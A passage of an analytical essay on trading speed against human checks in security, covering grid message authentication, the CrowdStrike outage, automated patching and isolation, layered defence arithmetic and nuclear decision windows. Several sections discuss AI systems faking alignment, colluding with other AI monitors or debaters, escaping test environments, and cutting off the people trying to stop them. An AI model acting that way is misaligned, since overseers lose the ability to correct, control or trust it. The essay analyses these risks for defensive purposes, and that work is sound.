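Products that use the new method exist. Brunner, who convenes the working group behind IEC 61850, describes a demonstration at a trade fair in Dallas in which devices fetched keys from a distribution centre and exchanged authenticated, routable GOOSE messages. Routable messages can travel between substations, and the standard requires authentication for them. Brunner considers security less pressing for messages that stay inside one substation.

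*OT Security Notes* (2026), lecture notes from LMU Munich, call adoption slow and manufacturer support limited. The notes still describe the old signature method, so they may be somewhat out of date. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that Salt River Project, an Arizona utility, put a line protection scheme with routable messages into service in March 2025, but it is unconfirmed whether that installation authenticates them. Nobody seems to have published a count of substations using the 2020 method.

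Slow adoption is unsurprising because older relays don't support the method, and a utility that wants it needs money and staff to run key distribution centres and issue certificates to its devices. People who still say that authentication takes too long are probably describing the 2007 standard.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, checked new software by releasing it gradually, which took time, but it did not do this for the updates it most wanted to send quickly.

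CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. The company released new versions in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It also sent out small files called Rapid Response Content, which the program used to recognise new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the files' purpose as responding to changing threats "at operational speed." The company sent these files to customers without a staged release.

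The failure began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition for this detection method had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for months because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look for the missing value.

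On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new patterns, one of which required specific content in the 21st field. An automatic validator approved them because its code was also written for 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, which was beyond the end of its list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the error crashed the computer. That part also loads early during startup, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

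CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that could not start were unable to download a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices, and Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) puts the figure at over 8.5 million. The outage disrupted airlines, banks and health services, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the sensors were back online.

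CrowdStrike's analysis lists six faults in its process, and most of the corrections add hardly any delay when a new threat appears. The assessment of that delay in the last column is not CrowdStrike's.

| Fault | Correction | Delay when a new threat appears |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values when engineers built the sensor | The build tools now compare them | None |
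| The sensor did not check whether it was reading past the end of its list | It now checks | Far less than a second |
| Tests of the new detection method always used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now try specific content in every field | None |
| The validator assumed 21 values | It now rejects patterns that need more values than the sensor supplies | Probably seconds |
| CrowdStrike did not run each new pattern in the actual sensor software | It now tests every pattern | Some time before release |
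| New patterns went to everyone at once | They now go to successively larger groups | Time to observe each group |

Customers can now also choose when and where to install these files. A hospital can wait until less critical computers have received them, but it then goes longer without the new protection.

Only the staged release requires a serious trade-off between safety and speed, and a rough calculation shows when staging is worthwhile. Suppose one update in 1,000 crashes every machine that receives it, and the company first sends each update to 1 percent of machines and waits an hour. If the company catches the fault in that hour, staging spares the other 99 percent a one-in-1,000 chance of a crash, but it leaves them without the update's protection for an hour longer. If a crash is as bad as a successful attack, staging is better unless attackers would get into more than one in 1,000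 of the waiting machines during that hour because they lack the update. For a fleet of 8.5 million machines, that threshold is about 8,400 successful attacks.

A very fast outbreak could exceed this. But CrowdStrike's analysis does not link the July update to an attack already under way. The fault crashed machines as soon as Windows sent the next relevant notification, so releasing the update to 1 percent of machines first would have revealed it quickly, with about 85,000 machines crashing.

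People wrote the rules in the faulty file, and CrowdStrike stresses that the file was separate from the AI models in its product. A company that let AI write and distribute such updates would produce more of them and would still need the same checks.

### How fast attackers exploit new flaws

The pressure to act quickly has grown since then. When a software maker discloses a flaw, attackers can study it and develop an exploit, a program or technique that uses the flaw to break in. Defenders have to install a fix, called a patch, before attackers use the exploit against them.

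The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by a coalition of security researchers, which measures the mean time from a vulnerability's disclosure to the first observed exploit. By its count, the mean fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. Its forecast is less than an hour by the end of 2026 and less than a minute by 2028.

Mean time to exploitation leaves out the majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. It measures the time until the first exploit seen anywhere, but a particular company may face one weeks later or never. Because the mean covers only observed attacks, it can also fall when researchers get better at noticing them.

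The mean time from disclosure to exploitation can also look too short for recent years. Many slow exploits of flaws disclosed in 2026, for example, have not happened yet. If attackers exploit half of the flaws after one day and the other half after 300 days, the true mean is about 150 days, but a researcher who calculates it 100 days after disclosure sees only the fast half and gets a mean of one day. The Cipher Brief does not report whether the tracker corrects for this, or how it treats flaws that attackers were already using before disclosure.

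The direction is still plausible, because AI now does some of the work of finding flaws. The same piece mentions Big Sleep, a Google system that found an unknown flaw in the widely used database software SQLite in 2024. It also cites Anthropic's early 2026 report that its Claude model had found more than 500 serious flaws in widely used open-source software. Anthropic describes a later model, Mythos Preview, as able to find and exploit unknown flaws with little or no human input. Defenders can use such tools too, but finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it on the affected machines.

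### Patching without approval

AI tools have also started to write patches, which a person usually reviews. The Cipher Brief argues that this review takes too long when an attacker needs only minutes.

As with missiles, whether review takes too long depends on how much time defenders have. If an exploit arrives a day after disclosure, there is time for an hour of review. A company that installs patches once a month leaves a new flaw open for about 15 days on average, so it would gain far more from patching daily than from skipping review. Review becomes the main obstacle only when every other step is already automatic and exploits arrive within about an hour. The tracker forecasts an average that short but has not yet measured one.

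Some attacks come too fast to wait for a human reviewer, who may be asleep. The case for unattended patching is strongest when a machine can be reached by anyone on the internet, an exploit is already circulating, and a failed patch would do little damage. It is weaker for a machine on an isolated network, because an attacker first has to get into the network.

A patch can also fail on many machines at once. An analyst who wrongly cuts off one laptop stops one employee from working, but an AI system that writes a faulty patch and installs it on 10,000 identical laptops may disable them all. Undoing the patch may be impossible if the laptops no longer start. A human reviewer might not notice such a fault. CrowdStrike's validator and tests missed the problem, and a person reading the file would have had to know that the sensor supplied only 20 values. For this kind of error, trying the patch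 on a few machines first is a better check than a reviewer's approval.

### Isolating machines automatically

Isolation means cutting a suspicious machine off from the network so that an intruder cannot use it to reach others. It needs no patch, so it can help even against a flaw that nobody has disclosed. Unlike automatic retaliation, it affects only the defender's own machines. An analyst can usually reconnect a machine in minutes, so it is reasonable to let software act first and have a person review the decision afterwards.

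How readily the software should act depends on what the machine does. Acting is better than waiting when the probability of a real attack is above the earlier threshold, F/(F + M). On an office laptop, a wrong block might lose someone an hour of work, while a missed intrusion could spread through the company. If the intrusion is 1,000 times as bad as the wrong block, the software should isolate the laptop once the probability of an attack passes about 0.1 percent. This policy is sensible even though nearly all the laptops it cuts off will be harmless.

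The same software may be watching a hospital computer that shows a patient's heart rhythm during an operation. If disconnecting that computer could do as much harm as the intrusion, the threshold is 50 percent, or 500 times as high. The laptops at the hospital's reception desks can keep nearly the same threshold as an office. The threshold should therefore depend on the machine's function, and somebody has to keep an accurate list of what each machine does. A heart monitor listed as a spare laptop would get the wrong threshold, much as the school in Minab had the wrong entry in a targeting database.

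False alarms add up quickly in large networks. Suppose a hospital has 5,000 connected machines and the software wrongly isolates one in 1,000 each day, or five machines a day. If one machine in 20 directly supports treatment, the hospital will lose one of those about every four days.

At a power plant, isolating an operator's computer may also leave the plant running under its local controllers while the staff can no longer see what it is doing. Fuloria and colleagues describe how the loss of a monitoring system could lead operators to shut equipment down as a precaution. An attacker could exploit this to cause a blackout without controlling any breakers, by producing traffic that looks like an intrusion and letting the automatic defence disconnect the plant's own computers.

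### Official advice on AI in control systems

In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as turbines, valves and circuit breakers. CISA, the American agency for cyber security and infrastructure, led the American contribution. The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies consulted security companies and infrastructure operators in writing it.

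The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. Although speed is the usual argument for removing the person, an AI system can be too slow for industrial equipment, especially if its data has to travel to a distant data centre. Herath and colleagues note that machine-learning methods for detecting intrusions have not met the time limits for trip messages, while simple rules and authentication codes have. Relays with fixed logic already make the fastest decisions on a power grid, so the need for speed does not by itself favour AI there.

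When AI changes how equipment runs, problems can grow before operators notice them. The guidance therefore recommends requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a reading passes a safety threshold or an independent sensor gives a conflicting reading. Its strongest warning is about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems because they can invent plausible but false information.

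Operators should also be able to do without the AI. The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control, and they want operators to decide beforehand how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch. A person cannot replace a relay that has to act within milliseconds, so its fallback must be another automatic device. For slower tasks, manual control can work well. After hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing breakers by hand.

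Crews can do this only if they still know how. The guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, and recommends training them to check its output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration or what they can see and hear. This is a sensible response to automation bias because it gives operators information that did not come from the AI. But the training takes working hours even in years when nothing goes wrong, which makes it easy for a utility to cut.

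The agencies also ask operators to compare an AI system's false positives with how often real problems occur, and to test the system away from live equipment first. Data should flow from the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over the AI does not gain a route to the equipment. This AI can still warn an operator about a failing generator, but it cannot isolate a machine or install a patch on that network by itself.

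The guidance uses "limit", which is weaker than "forbid". It does not specify how much time a person needs to make a real decision, or how operators should judge a defensive tool that may have to act within a minute. It mentions autonomous defence only as an example of AI use on business networks. A utility could reasonably let software isolate office computers but require an operator's approval before anything disconnects a machine in the control room.

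## Why a capable adversary can defeat layered security

Layered security, or defence in depth, puts several safeguards in series so that an attacker must defeat each one. An attacker who wants to black out part of a well-protected grid, for example, has to get into the utility's office network, cross into the control network, and then forge a message that the relays accept.

Sceptics think it protects less than it seems to. Their argument matters for speed because layers often cost time, and waiting for a check seems pointless if a capable adversary will get past it anyway. The argument runs:

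1. Every layer has flaws.
2. A capable adversary finds them.
3. The layers share weaknesses, so one discovery may defeat several of them.
4. An adversary can keep trying.
5. Therefore a capable enough adversary gets through, however many layers there are.

The first step is hard to dispute, although a flaw in one layer may do no harm if another layer stops the attacks it lets through. In the Virginia Tech test, a check on message numbers caught the replayed messages that authentication codes had accepted.

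### Layers that fail together

Suppose each of three layers lets 10 percent of attacks through. If the layers fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose half of each layer's failures have one shared cause, such as a stolen password that opens all three. That cause is present in 5 percent of attacks, and every layer fails in those attacks. The remaining failures seldom coincide, so about 5 percent of attacks get past all three layers, 50 times the figure for independent layers.

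More generally, let f be the probability that a layer fails and b the share of its failures that come from the common cause. Two or more layers, n in all, then fail together with a probability of roughly

b × f + ((1 − b) × f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks quickly as n grows, but the first does not change. With f at 10 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Layers | Independent failures | A tenth from a shared cause | Half from a shared cause |
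|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. NASA engineer Jones points out in the presentation *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (2025) that no number of backups can push the risk below the probability of the common cause. Jones puts common causes at about a tenth of all failures, as in the third column, and says that using more than two or three identical units usually adds little.

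Aircraft and rockets have lost all their redundant parts to a single cause. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean in 1982 and lost all four engines, although it could have flown on one. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft glided out of the ash. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle, shut down, and passed control to its backup. The backup was identical, so it failed for the same reason a few milliseconds later, and the rocket broke up.

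Downer explains that engineers multiply the layers' small failure probabilities to claim a reliability far higher than any laboratory test could demonstrate. If the layers are less independent than the engineers assume, nobody may notice until they all fail.

The third step of the sceptics' argument therefore describes many real systems. But designers can partly control how much the layers share. Jones recommends using components from different makers, based on different technologies, and keeping them apart, with no common power supply or control. In the formula, these measures reduce b. If Ariane's second computer had run different software, it might have kept the rocket on course.

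### An adversary who chooses the moment

Unlike a natural hazard, an attacker looks for the moment when several safeguards are down. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probability models developed for accidents also give insight into security. But the same failure rates can imply a very different risk when someone is exploiting the failures.

Suppose a building's alarm, cameras and night patrol are each out of action on 10 percent of days, at random and independently. A burglar who picks a day blindly has a 0.1 percent chance of finding all three down. A burglar who can see what is working, perhaps with help from an employee, and is willing to wait a year finds such a day with probability 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 percent. This burglar never makes a failed attempt that might alert anyone. An attacker can also make the failures coincide, for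 instance by cutting the power to the alarm and the cameras.

*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that attackers often have knowledge defenders lack, so defenders cannot produce valid probabilities for what attackers will do. A 10 percent failure rate for a security layer usually describes past attackers, and someone with a new technique might get past that layer every time.

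The probabilities of accidental failures multiply across layers, but the work of an attacker who has time to study each layer only adds up. If each layer takes a month to crack, three take three months, and an organisation that can spend a year on the problem can get through twelve. But if defenders replace every layer after two months, a single team's first discovery is out of date before it has cracked the third layer. Three teams working at once would still succeed, since they need only one month.

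Repeated attempts help the attacker too. If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or 63 percent for 1,000 tries. This assumes that the tries are independent and that nobody detects them.

The tries may not be independent. If 0.1 percent is the defenders' estimate of the chance that a flaw exists, and there isn't one, every try will fail. But an attacker may learn from each failure. Arbital's article *AI safety mindset* describes a program that compares a 20-character password with the stored one and stops at the first wrong character. A guess that starts correctly takes slightly longer to fail, so an attacker who times the replies can find the password one character at a time. If the password consists of lower-case letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, but the attacker has to test at most 520 guesses, repeating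 each one often enough to measure the difference in time.

A similar leak in the radio lock in *Dr. Strangelove* would have cut the number of combinations the president had to try from 17,576 to at most 78. Trying all 78 at the same rate would have taken less than 16 minutes, so the recall would have reached the bombers before they entered Soviet radar cover.

Detection matters even more. Let p be the probability that a try succeeds and d the probability that the defenders notice a failed one, after which they shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who never gives up then succeeds with probability

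p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success and failed attempts are never detected, an attacker who keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually. If the defenders notice just 1 percent of failed attempts and shut the attacker out when they do, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding drops to about 9 percent. If they notice 10 percent, it drops to about 1 percent, so even a poor alarm is worth having. But a hacker is harder to shut out than a burglar, who goes to prison, because a hacker can return from another computer under another name.

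### Sagan's case against adding more guards

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) warned that more guards might make the sites less secure, and gave three reasons.

The first is that an extra component can itself cause the whole system to fail. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his illustration, in which 40 percent of aircraft engine failures also destroy the other engines, for example by starting a fire. Suppose each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing on a flight, an unrealistically high figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. The chance of losing all the engines is 1 percent with one engine, 0.8 percent with two, 1.2 percent with three and 1.6 percent with four. Boeing used this kind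 of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

A single guard who secretly works for the attackers can defeat the whole force, and adding guards makes it more likely that the force includes one. If one guard in 100 would help the attackers, a force of five has about a 5 percent chance of including such a person, and a force of 20 has about an 18 percent chance.

Sagan's second reason is shirking, where people rely on others to do the checking. The same habit weakens long chains of approval. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Workers had apparently installed switches upside down, and reviews by more than 100 people missed the error.

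The third is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a backup exists. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber booster seal from closing in time. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them of a second seal. The cold impaired both seals, so this was also a common-cause failure.

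Norman adds a fourth problem, which is that the most dedicated workers bypass safeguards that get in the way of their work. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords that are hard to remember. A slow layer may therefore exist in policy but not in practice, as with the Minuteman launch code if Bruce Blair was right that it was set to eight zeros.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn replied that Sagan had given a warning, not a case against hiring guards. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn changed only that last assumption, so that each additional guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. If each guard has an independent chance of stopping an attack, a force of six then stops about 91 percent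 of attacks. No public data show which version is closer to the truth. Bunn suggested collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into real facilities.

A larger force can also cope better with a traitor. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the fight becomes four against four. With 20 guards, it would be 19 against four. More staff also makes it possible to require two people for every critical task, so one traitor can't act alone.

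Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a computer simulation to test Sagan's three reasons why adding guards can reduce security. Infiltration made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make security fall. But the model keeps the capacity to supervise guards fixed while their number rises, and this assumption largely produces the result. This suggests that a site hiring more guards should expand its supervision too.

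Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy in Sagan's sense had little relevance to nuclear sites. Unlike a spare engine, one guard usually can't do the whole job. Sagan's reasons show that adding a layer can make a system less safe, not that most existing layers do harm, so designers have to check that a new layer helps.

### Shared weaknesses in AI alignment methods

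AI developers also rely on layers of safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined how far these layers overlap in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. They note that ten methods that always fail together protect no better than one.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies train AI today. They train a system on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on the guidance of a supervisor less capable than the system itself. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

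- AI abilities become extreme or grow in sudden jumps.
- The system learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

A developer who uses all three methods may therefore have little more protection than one method would provide.

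Two other methods complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Together they cover nearly all seven conditions, but neither ensures that good behaviour carries over to new situations. In the analysis, only Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, avoids this problem. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable for the foreseeable future, so a company that fears falling behind would have a strong incentive not to use it.

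They call their analysis exploratory, and they reached their judgements by reasoning, not experiment. Two methods with the same weakness may not fail at the same time, so the comparison does not give a value for b.

One objection is that we can learn little about an intelligent adversary from correlations between accidental failures, because the adversary can make unrelated failures happen together. Debate fails if the two debaters secretly cooperate, and representation engineering fails if the system learned to deceive before developers applied the method. Although these weaknesses are different, an AI system that both deceived its developers and cooperated with its opponent in the debate would defeat both methods.

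This objection is serious because some of the feared failures involve an AI working against its developers. But it still matters whether the layers share a weakness. An adversary can get past two layers that do with a single trick. If their weaknesses differ, it needs a second trick, and each one gives the developers another chance to notice.

### Delay against response time

The main reply to the sceptics is that a layer can be useful even if it never stops anyone permanently. Bunn writes that a security system must "detect, delay, and defeat" attackers, so the barriers only have to hold until the guards arrive.

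Suppose a site has three barriers that each take an attacker 10 minutes to get through, and guards who need 20 minutes to respond. If an alarm goes off when the attacker starts on the first barrier, the guards arrive with 10 minutes to spare. If it goes off only at the second, they arrive just as the attacker gets through the third, and if it goes off only at the third, they are 10 minutes late. The condition for success is

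delay remaining after detection > response time

A barrier in front of the first sensor contributes nothing to the left side, however strong it is.

An attacker who is ten times faster gets through the same three barriers in three minutes, 17 minutes before the guards arrive. Even an attacker who is only 50 percent faster uses up the whole margin, because the barriers then take 20 minutes to pass instead of 30, and the guards need 20 minutes to arrive.

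The defenders could add barriers, but they would need more than 20 in all to hold this attacker for over 20 minutes, and everyone who works there would have to pass them too. Or they could respond in under three minutes. A system that locks the doors automatically within a minute would stop even an attacker 20 times faster than the first. So as attackers become faster, defenders who rely on delay face new pressure to automate. This pressure is most likely in computer networks, where software can speed up nearly every step of an attack.

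Some delays don't shrink when the attacker speeds up. If a computer accepts one guess every 10 seconds, trying 10,000 possible codes takes almost 28 hours. To try them faster, the attacker has to find a way around the limit.

The automatic response can also be modest. Locking a door or isolating a computer gives a person time to decide what to do next, so the need to act faster than the attacker doesn't by itself justify a machine that shoots the intruder.

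### How the fast response becomes a target

A system that responds within seconds has to skip some of the usual checks, so an attacker may find it easier to misuse its response than to get past the security layers.

One way an adversary can defeat layered security is to fake the event that triggers it. Arbital quotes a joke about SmartWater, a liquid with a unique code that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. The speaker would rather paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police. The police would correctly read a genuine code, but take the goods from their rightful owner.

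Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe the same danger in software that learns to recognise attacks. An adversary who studies the software can flood it with harmless activity that looks dangerous while making a real attack harder to detect. Feldman and colleagues add that many systems may build on a few publicly available models, which an adversary can download and study. Adapting a public model to a military task changes only part of it, so weaknesses in the original probably remain. A trick that works against one system might therefore work against all of them.

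An accidental false alarm comes at a random time, but an attacker can choose when to cause one. In the earlier hospital example, an attacker who knew what triggered the software might get it to isolate all 5,000 machines at once during an emergency. Or the attacker might cause false alarms every day until the staff turned the software off, and then attack.

Faster triggers are easier to fake because they require less evidence. It can be right for software to isolate a laptop when the probability of an attack passes 0.1 percent, but an attacker then needs to fake very little evidence to trigger the isolation. If a missile defense crew decides after 9 seconds of radar data instead of 18, a decoy has to look like a missile for only half as long.

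An adversary can also defeat layered security by capturing the authority to act. General Ripper did not need to break into a bomber base because Plan R had already given him the power to launch. Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, warns that threats from inside a nuclear command system can be especially devastating. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that organisations often wrongly assume background checks solve the problem.

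Careful selection can make an organisation complacent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* argues that organisations with elite staff tend to assume that disloyalty happens elsewhere. Its example is Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, who kept Sikh bodyguards after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in June 1984. Two of them killed her that October. Guards outside could not have helped, because the killers were already next to her with guns.

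Pre-delegation increases the number of people who can act alone. If ten officers have this power and each has a 0.1 percent chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 1 percent a year. Requiring two officers to agree makes misuse much less likely but brings back the delay that pre-delegation was meant to remove.

Like a bodyguard, an AI system that controls the fast response has already been let inside the barriers around the site, so they don't help if it acts against its operators. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of the test environments meant to contain them. An agent that did this while running a network's defences would already have permission to cut off the people trying to stop it.

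A second AI system would be fast enough to watch the first. But two copies of the same model might miss the same things, as Ariane's computers did, or they might cooperate. A simple mechanical limit on the first system's actions is harder for it to influence, though less flexible.

### What follows from the argument

A capable adversary's ability to get through layered security doesn't by itself justify dropping the layers that slow defenders down, because imperfect layers can still stop many attacks. Even when half the failures have a shared cause, three layers let through 5 percent of attacks, compared with 10 percent for one layer and 100 percent for none.

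Most attackers are also less capable than the one in the argument, and layers catch accidental mistakes as well as attacks. Even the best attackers may have to switch to a harder method. Arbital notes that good computer security can force a major government to send someone to break into a home because it can't read the files over the internet. A break-in takes longer, carries more risk, and is hard to repeat against many targets.

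Another problem with the conclusion is that an adversary clever enough to defeat three layers can probably find out what triggers the automatic response that replaced them. If no safeguard can withstand this adversary, there is no reason to expect that the fast response can.

Removing a particular layer can still be right. In the table's third column, adding a fourth layer lowers the share of attacks that get through only from about 1.07 to 1.01 percent. If that layer takes five seconds of a 12-second decision window, the defenders may well be better off without it, because it adds little protection for the time it takes. They can establish this without assuming that the adversary is unstoppable.

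A second, better-supported conclusion is that defenders should build fewer and stronger layers. A single layer that lets through 1 percent of attacks stops more attacks than ten layers that each let through 10 percent if more than a tenth of the failures in those ten layers come from a shared cause. Jones considers a share of about a tenth typical for accidents, and an intelligent attacker will try to increase it.

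Simple systems are also easier to check. Arbital gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Its designers added a part that sent each letter back through the wheels. This made the cipher more complicated, but it also meant no letter could be encrypted as itself, which helped the codebreakers.

Nobody can be sure a layer stops 99 percent of attacks, especially by adversaries it has never faced. Defenders relying on a single layer have no backup if it has an unknown flaw, and they may have little time to respond after the alarm. Two or three good layers with different weaknesses are usually safer than one that seems perfect.

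The third conclusion is to avoid creating the dangerous authority. Arbital imagines asking a security professional for an operating system that nobody can hack for a century, with the fate of the world at stake. The right answer, it says, is "Please don't have the fate of the world depend on that." Applied to AI, this means developers should build systems whose goals don't include causing harm and treat containment only as a backup. A critic commenting on the article found it much more speculative that training an impressive AI would produce a malicious superintelligence. But the advice about authority doesn't depend on that prediction. A network defence that can block traffic but not strike back cannot attack a hospital, whether the cause is a faked trigger, a disloyal employee or a software fault.

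This protection doesn't weaken as adversaries improve, but the authority is also missing when the defenders need it. A captain cannot reasonably give up the ship's automatic gun if the alternative is to be hit by the next missile. But a government whose submarines can retaliate after an attack can refuse to build an automatic launch system, because it loses very little by waiting for a person to decide.

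## Ways to respond fast while keeping checks

Submarines that can survive an attack give a government time to decide without weakening any check. Ships and computer networks can gain time as well. When there still isn't enough time, a person can often do the checking beforehand, or a machine can do it on the spot.

### Seeing the attack sooner

In the missile example, a radar 20 metres above the water left the crew about 12 seconds for judgement against a missile skimming the sea at 1 km per second. Suppose an aircraft carries the radar at 3,000 metres instead. The detection distance becomes

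4.12 × (√3,000 + √5) ≈ 235 km

and the decision window grows to (235 − 5)/1 − 5 − 6 = 219 seconds. Against a missile at 2 km per second, which left practically no window before, the crew would have about 104 seconds.

In quiet waters, the crew needed about 28 seconds of radar sweeps to be 99 percent sure that a contact was an attack, and they now have several times that long. They could set aside time for a second shot at the missile, which travels at 1 km per second, and still have about 205 seconds for judgement.

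An enemy can remove much of this extra time by firing from closer. No radar detects a missile before launch, so a launch from 60 km away leaves 44 seconds. The aircraft also must stay in the air around the clock, and an enemy may shoot it down or jam its link to the ship. The formula accounts only for the horizon, but a radar also needs enough power to pick out a small missile among reflections from the waves. Extra time also doesn't guarantee a good decision, since Captain Rogers of the Vincennes shot down an airliner even though he had about 220 seconds to decide.

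People disagree about whether AI gives decision-makers more time or less. The Federation of American Scientists policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that AI will give them more time, because software could process satellite and radar data faster. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning from Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto that fast processing could shorten the time for decisions and leave fewer chances to defuse a crisis.

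Both can be right, because the effect depends on how the saved time is used. Time saved on assessing a nuclear warning gives the president longer to decide, as in the earlier launch timeline. When staff plan an attack, they can just as easily use the saved time to approve more targets. A commander who wants them to spend it on judgement would have to set a minimum review time for each target.

### Hardening and the secure second strike

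Hardening means making an attack do less damage if it succeeds. It lowers M, the harm from a missed attack, in the threshold F/(F + M), so a defender can wait for better evidence. In the office network example, an intrusion was 1,000 times as bad as wrongly isolating a laptop, and software was right to act at a probability of 0.1 percent. If the company keeps offline copies of its data and has practised restoring them, an intrusion might be only 50 times as bad, which raises the threshold to 1/51, or about 2 percent. But copies don't help when the intruder wants to publish stolen files, and a navy can do little to a destroyer to limit the damage from a large missile.

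In nuclear strategy, a secure second strike has the same effect. Suppose a country has 400 warheads in silos and 300 on submarines at sea, and its leaders think 100 are enough to deter anyone. An attack that destroyed every silo would still leave 300, so the leaders can wait to find out whether a warning is real. If all 700 warheads were in silos, the same attack might leave nothing, and a president with ten minutes to decide would be under great pressure to fire.

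Submarines give a leader the same reason to wait that Colonel Yarynich saw in Perimeter, without a machine that delegates the launch. Somebody still has to give the order, even if an attack has destroyed the government. Every new British prime minister therefore writes to the commanders of the country's missile submarines with instructions for that case. These letters are also a form of pre-delegation, but a commander can spend days listening for signs that Britain still exists before acting on them.

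Those who favour launching on warning reasonably object that waiting gives up the chance to hit the enemy's remaining missiles before they take off. This matters only if the enemy has held back many missiles in places where they can be hit. The benefit also has to outweigh the risk of starting a war because a faulty chip caused a false alarm.

Shanahan worries that AI could help an enemy find the submarines, and a second strike would then no longer be secure. A new method that finds one submarine will probably find the others too, which makes finding all of them more likely than if each detection were independent. If an enemy had an independent 30 percent chance of finding each of four submarines, it would have only about a 0.8 percent chance (0.3⁴) of finding all four. Mobile launchers and bombers provide some protection, because a method that finds submarines may not find them.

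A country with a secure second strike can also let its other missiles take longer to launch, for example by storing the warheads separately. Diplomats call this de-alerting. India has promoted it at the United Nations since 1998, in a yearly resolution on reducing nuclear danger, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A one-hour delay would have been long enough to expose the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983. De-alerting could backfire in a crisis, because a country that starts putting warheads back on missiles may look as if it is preparing to attack.

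### Approving a mode in advance

The captain in the earlier example allowed automatic fire for two hours, and only at objects flying below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres a second. An adversary who learns these limits will try to stay outside them.

Good limits let the machine act alone only against threats that a person would be too slow to judge. An enemy can avoid the gun's automatic mode by slowing its missile or flying it higher, but either change gives an officer more time to approve a shot. If the missile slows to 240 metres per second, it takes 94 seconds to get from the horizon to the 5 km line, which leaves the officer about 83 seconds. If it keeps its speed of 1 km per second but flies at an altitude of 150 metres, the radar detects it at about 69 km, and the officer has 53 seconds.

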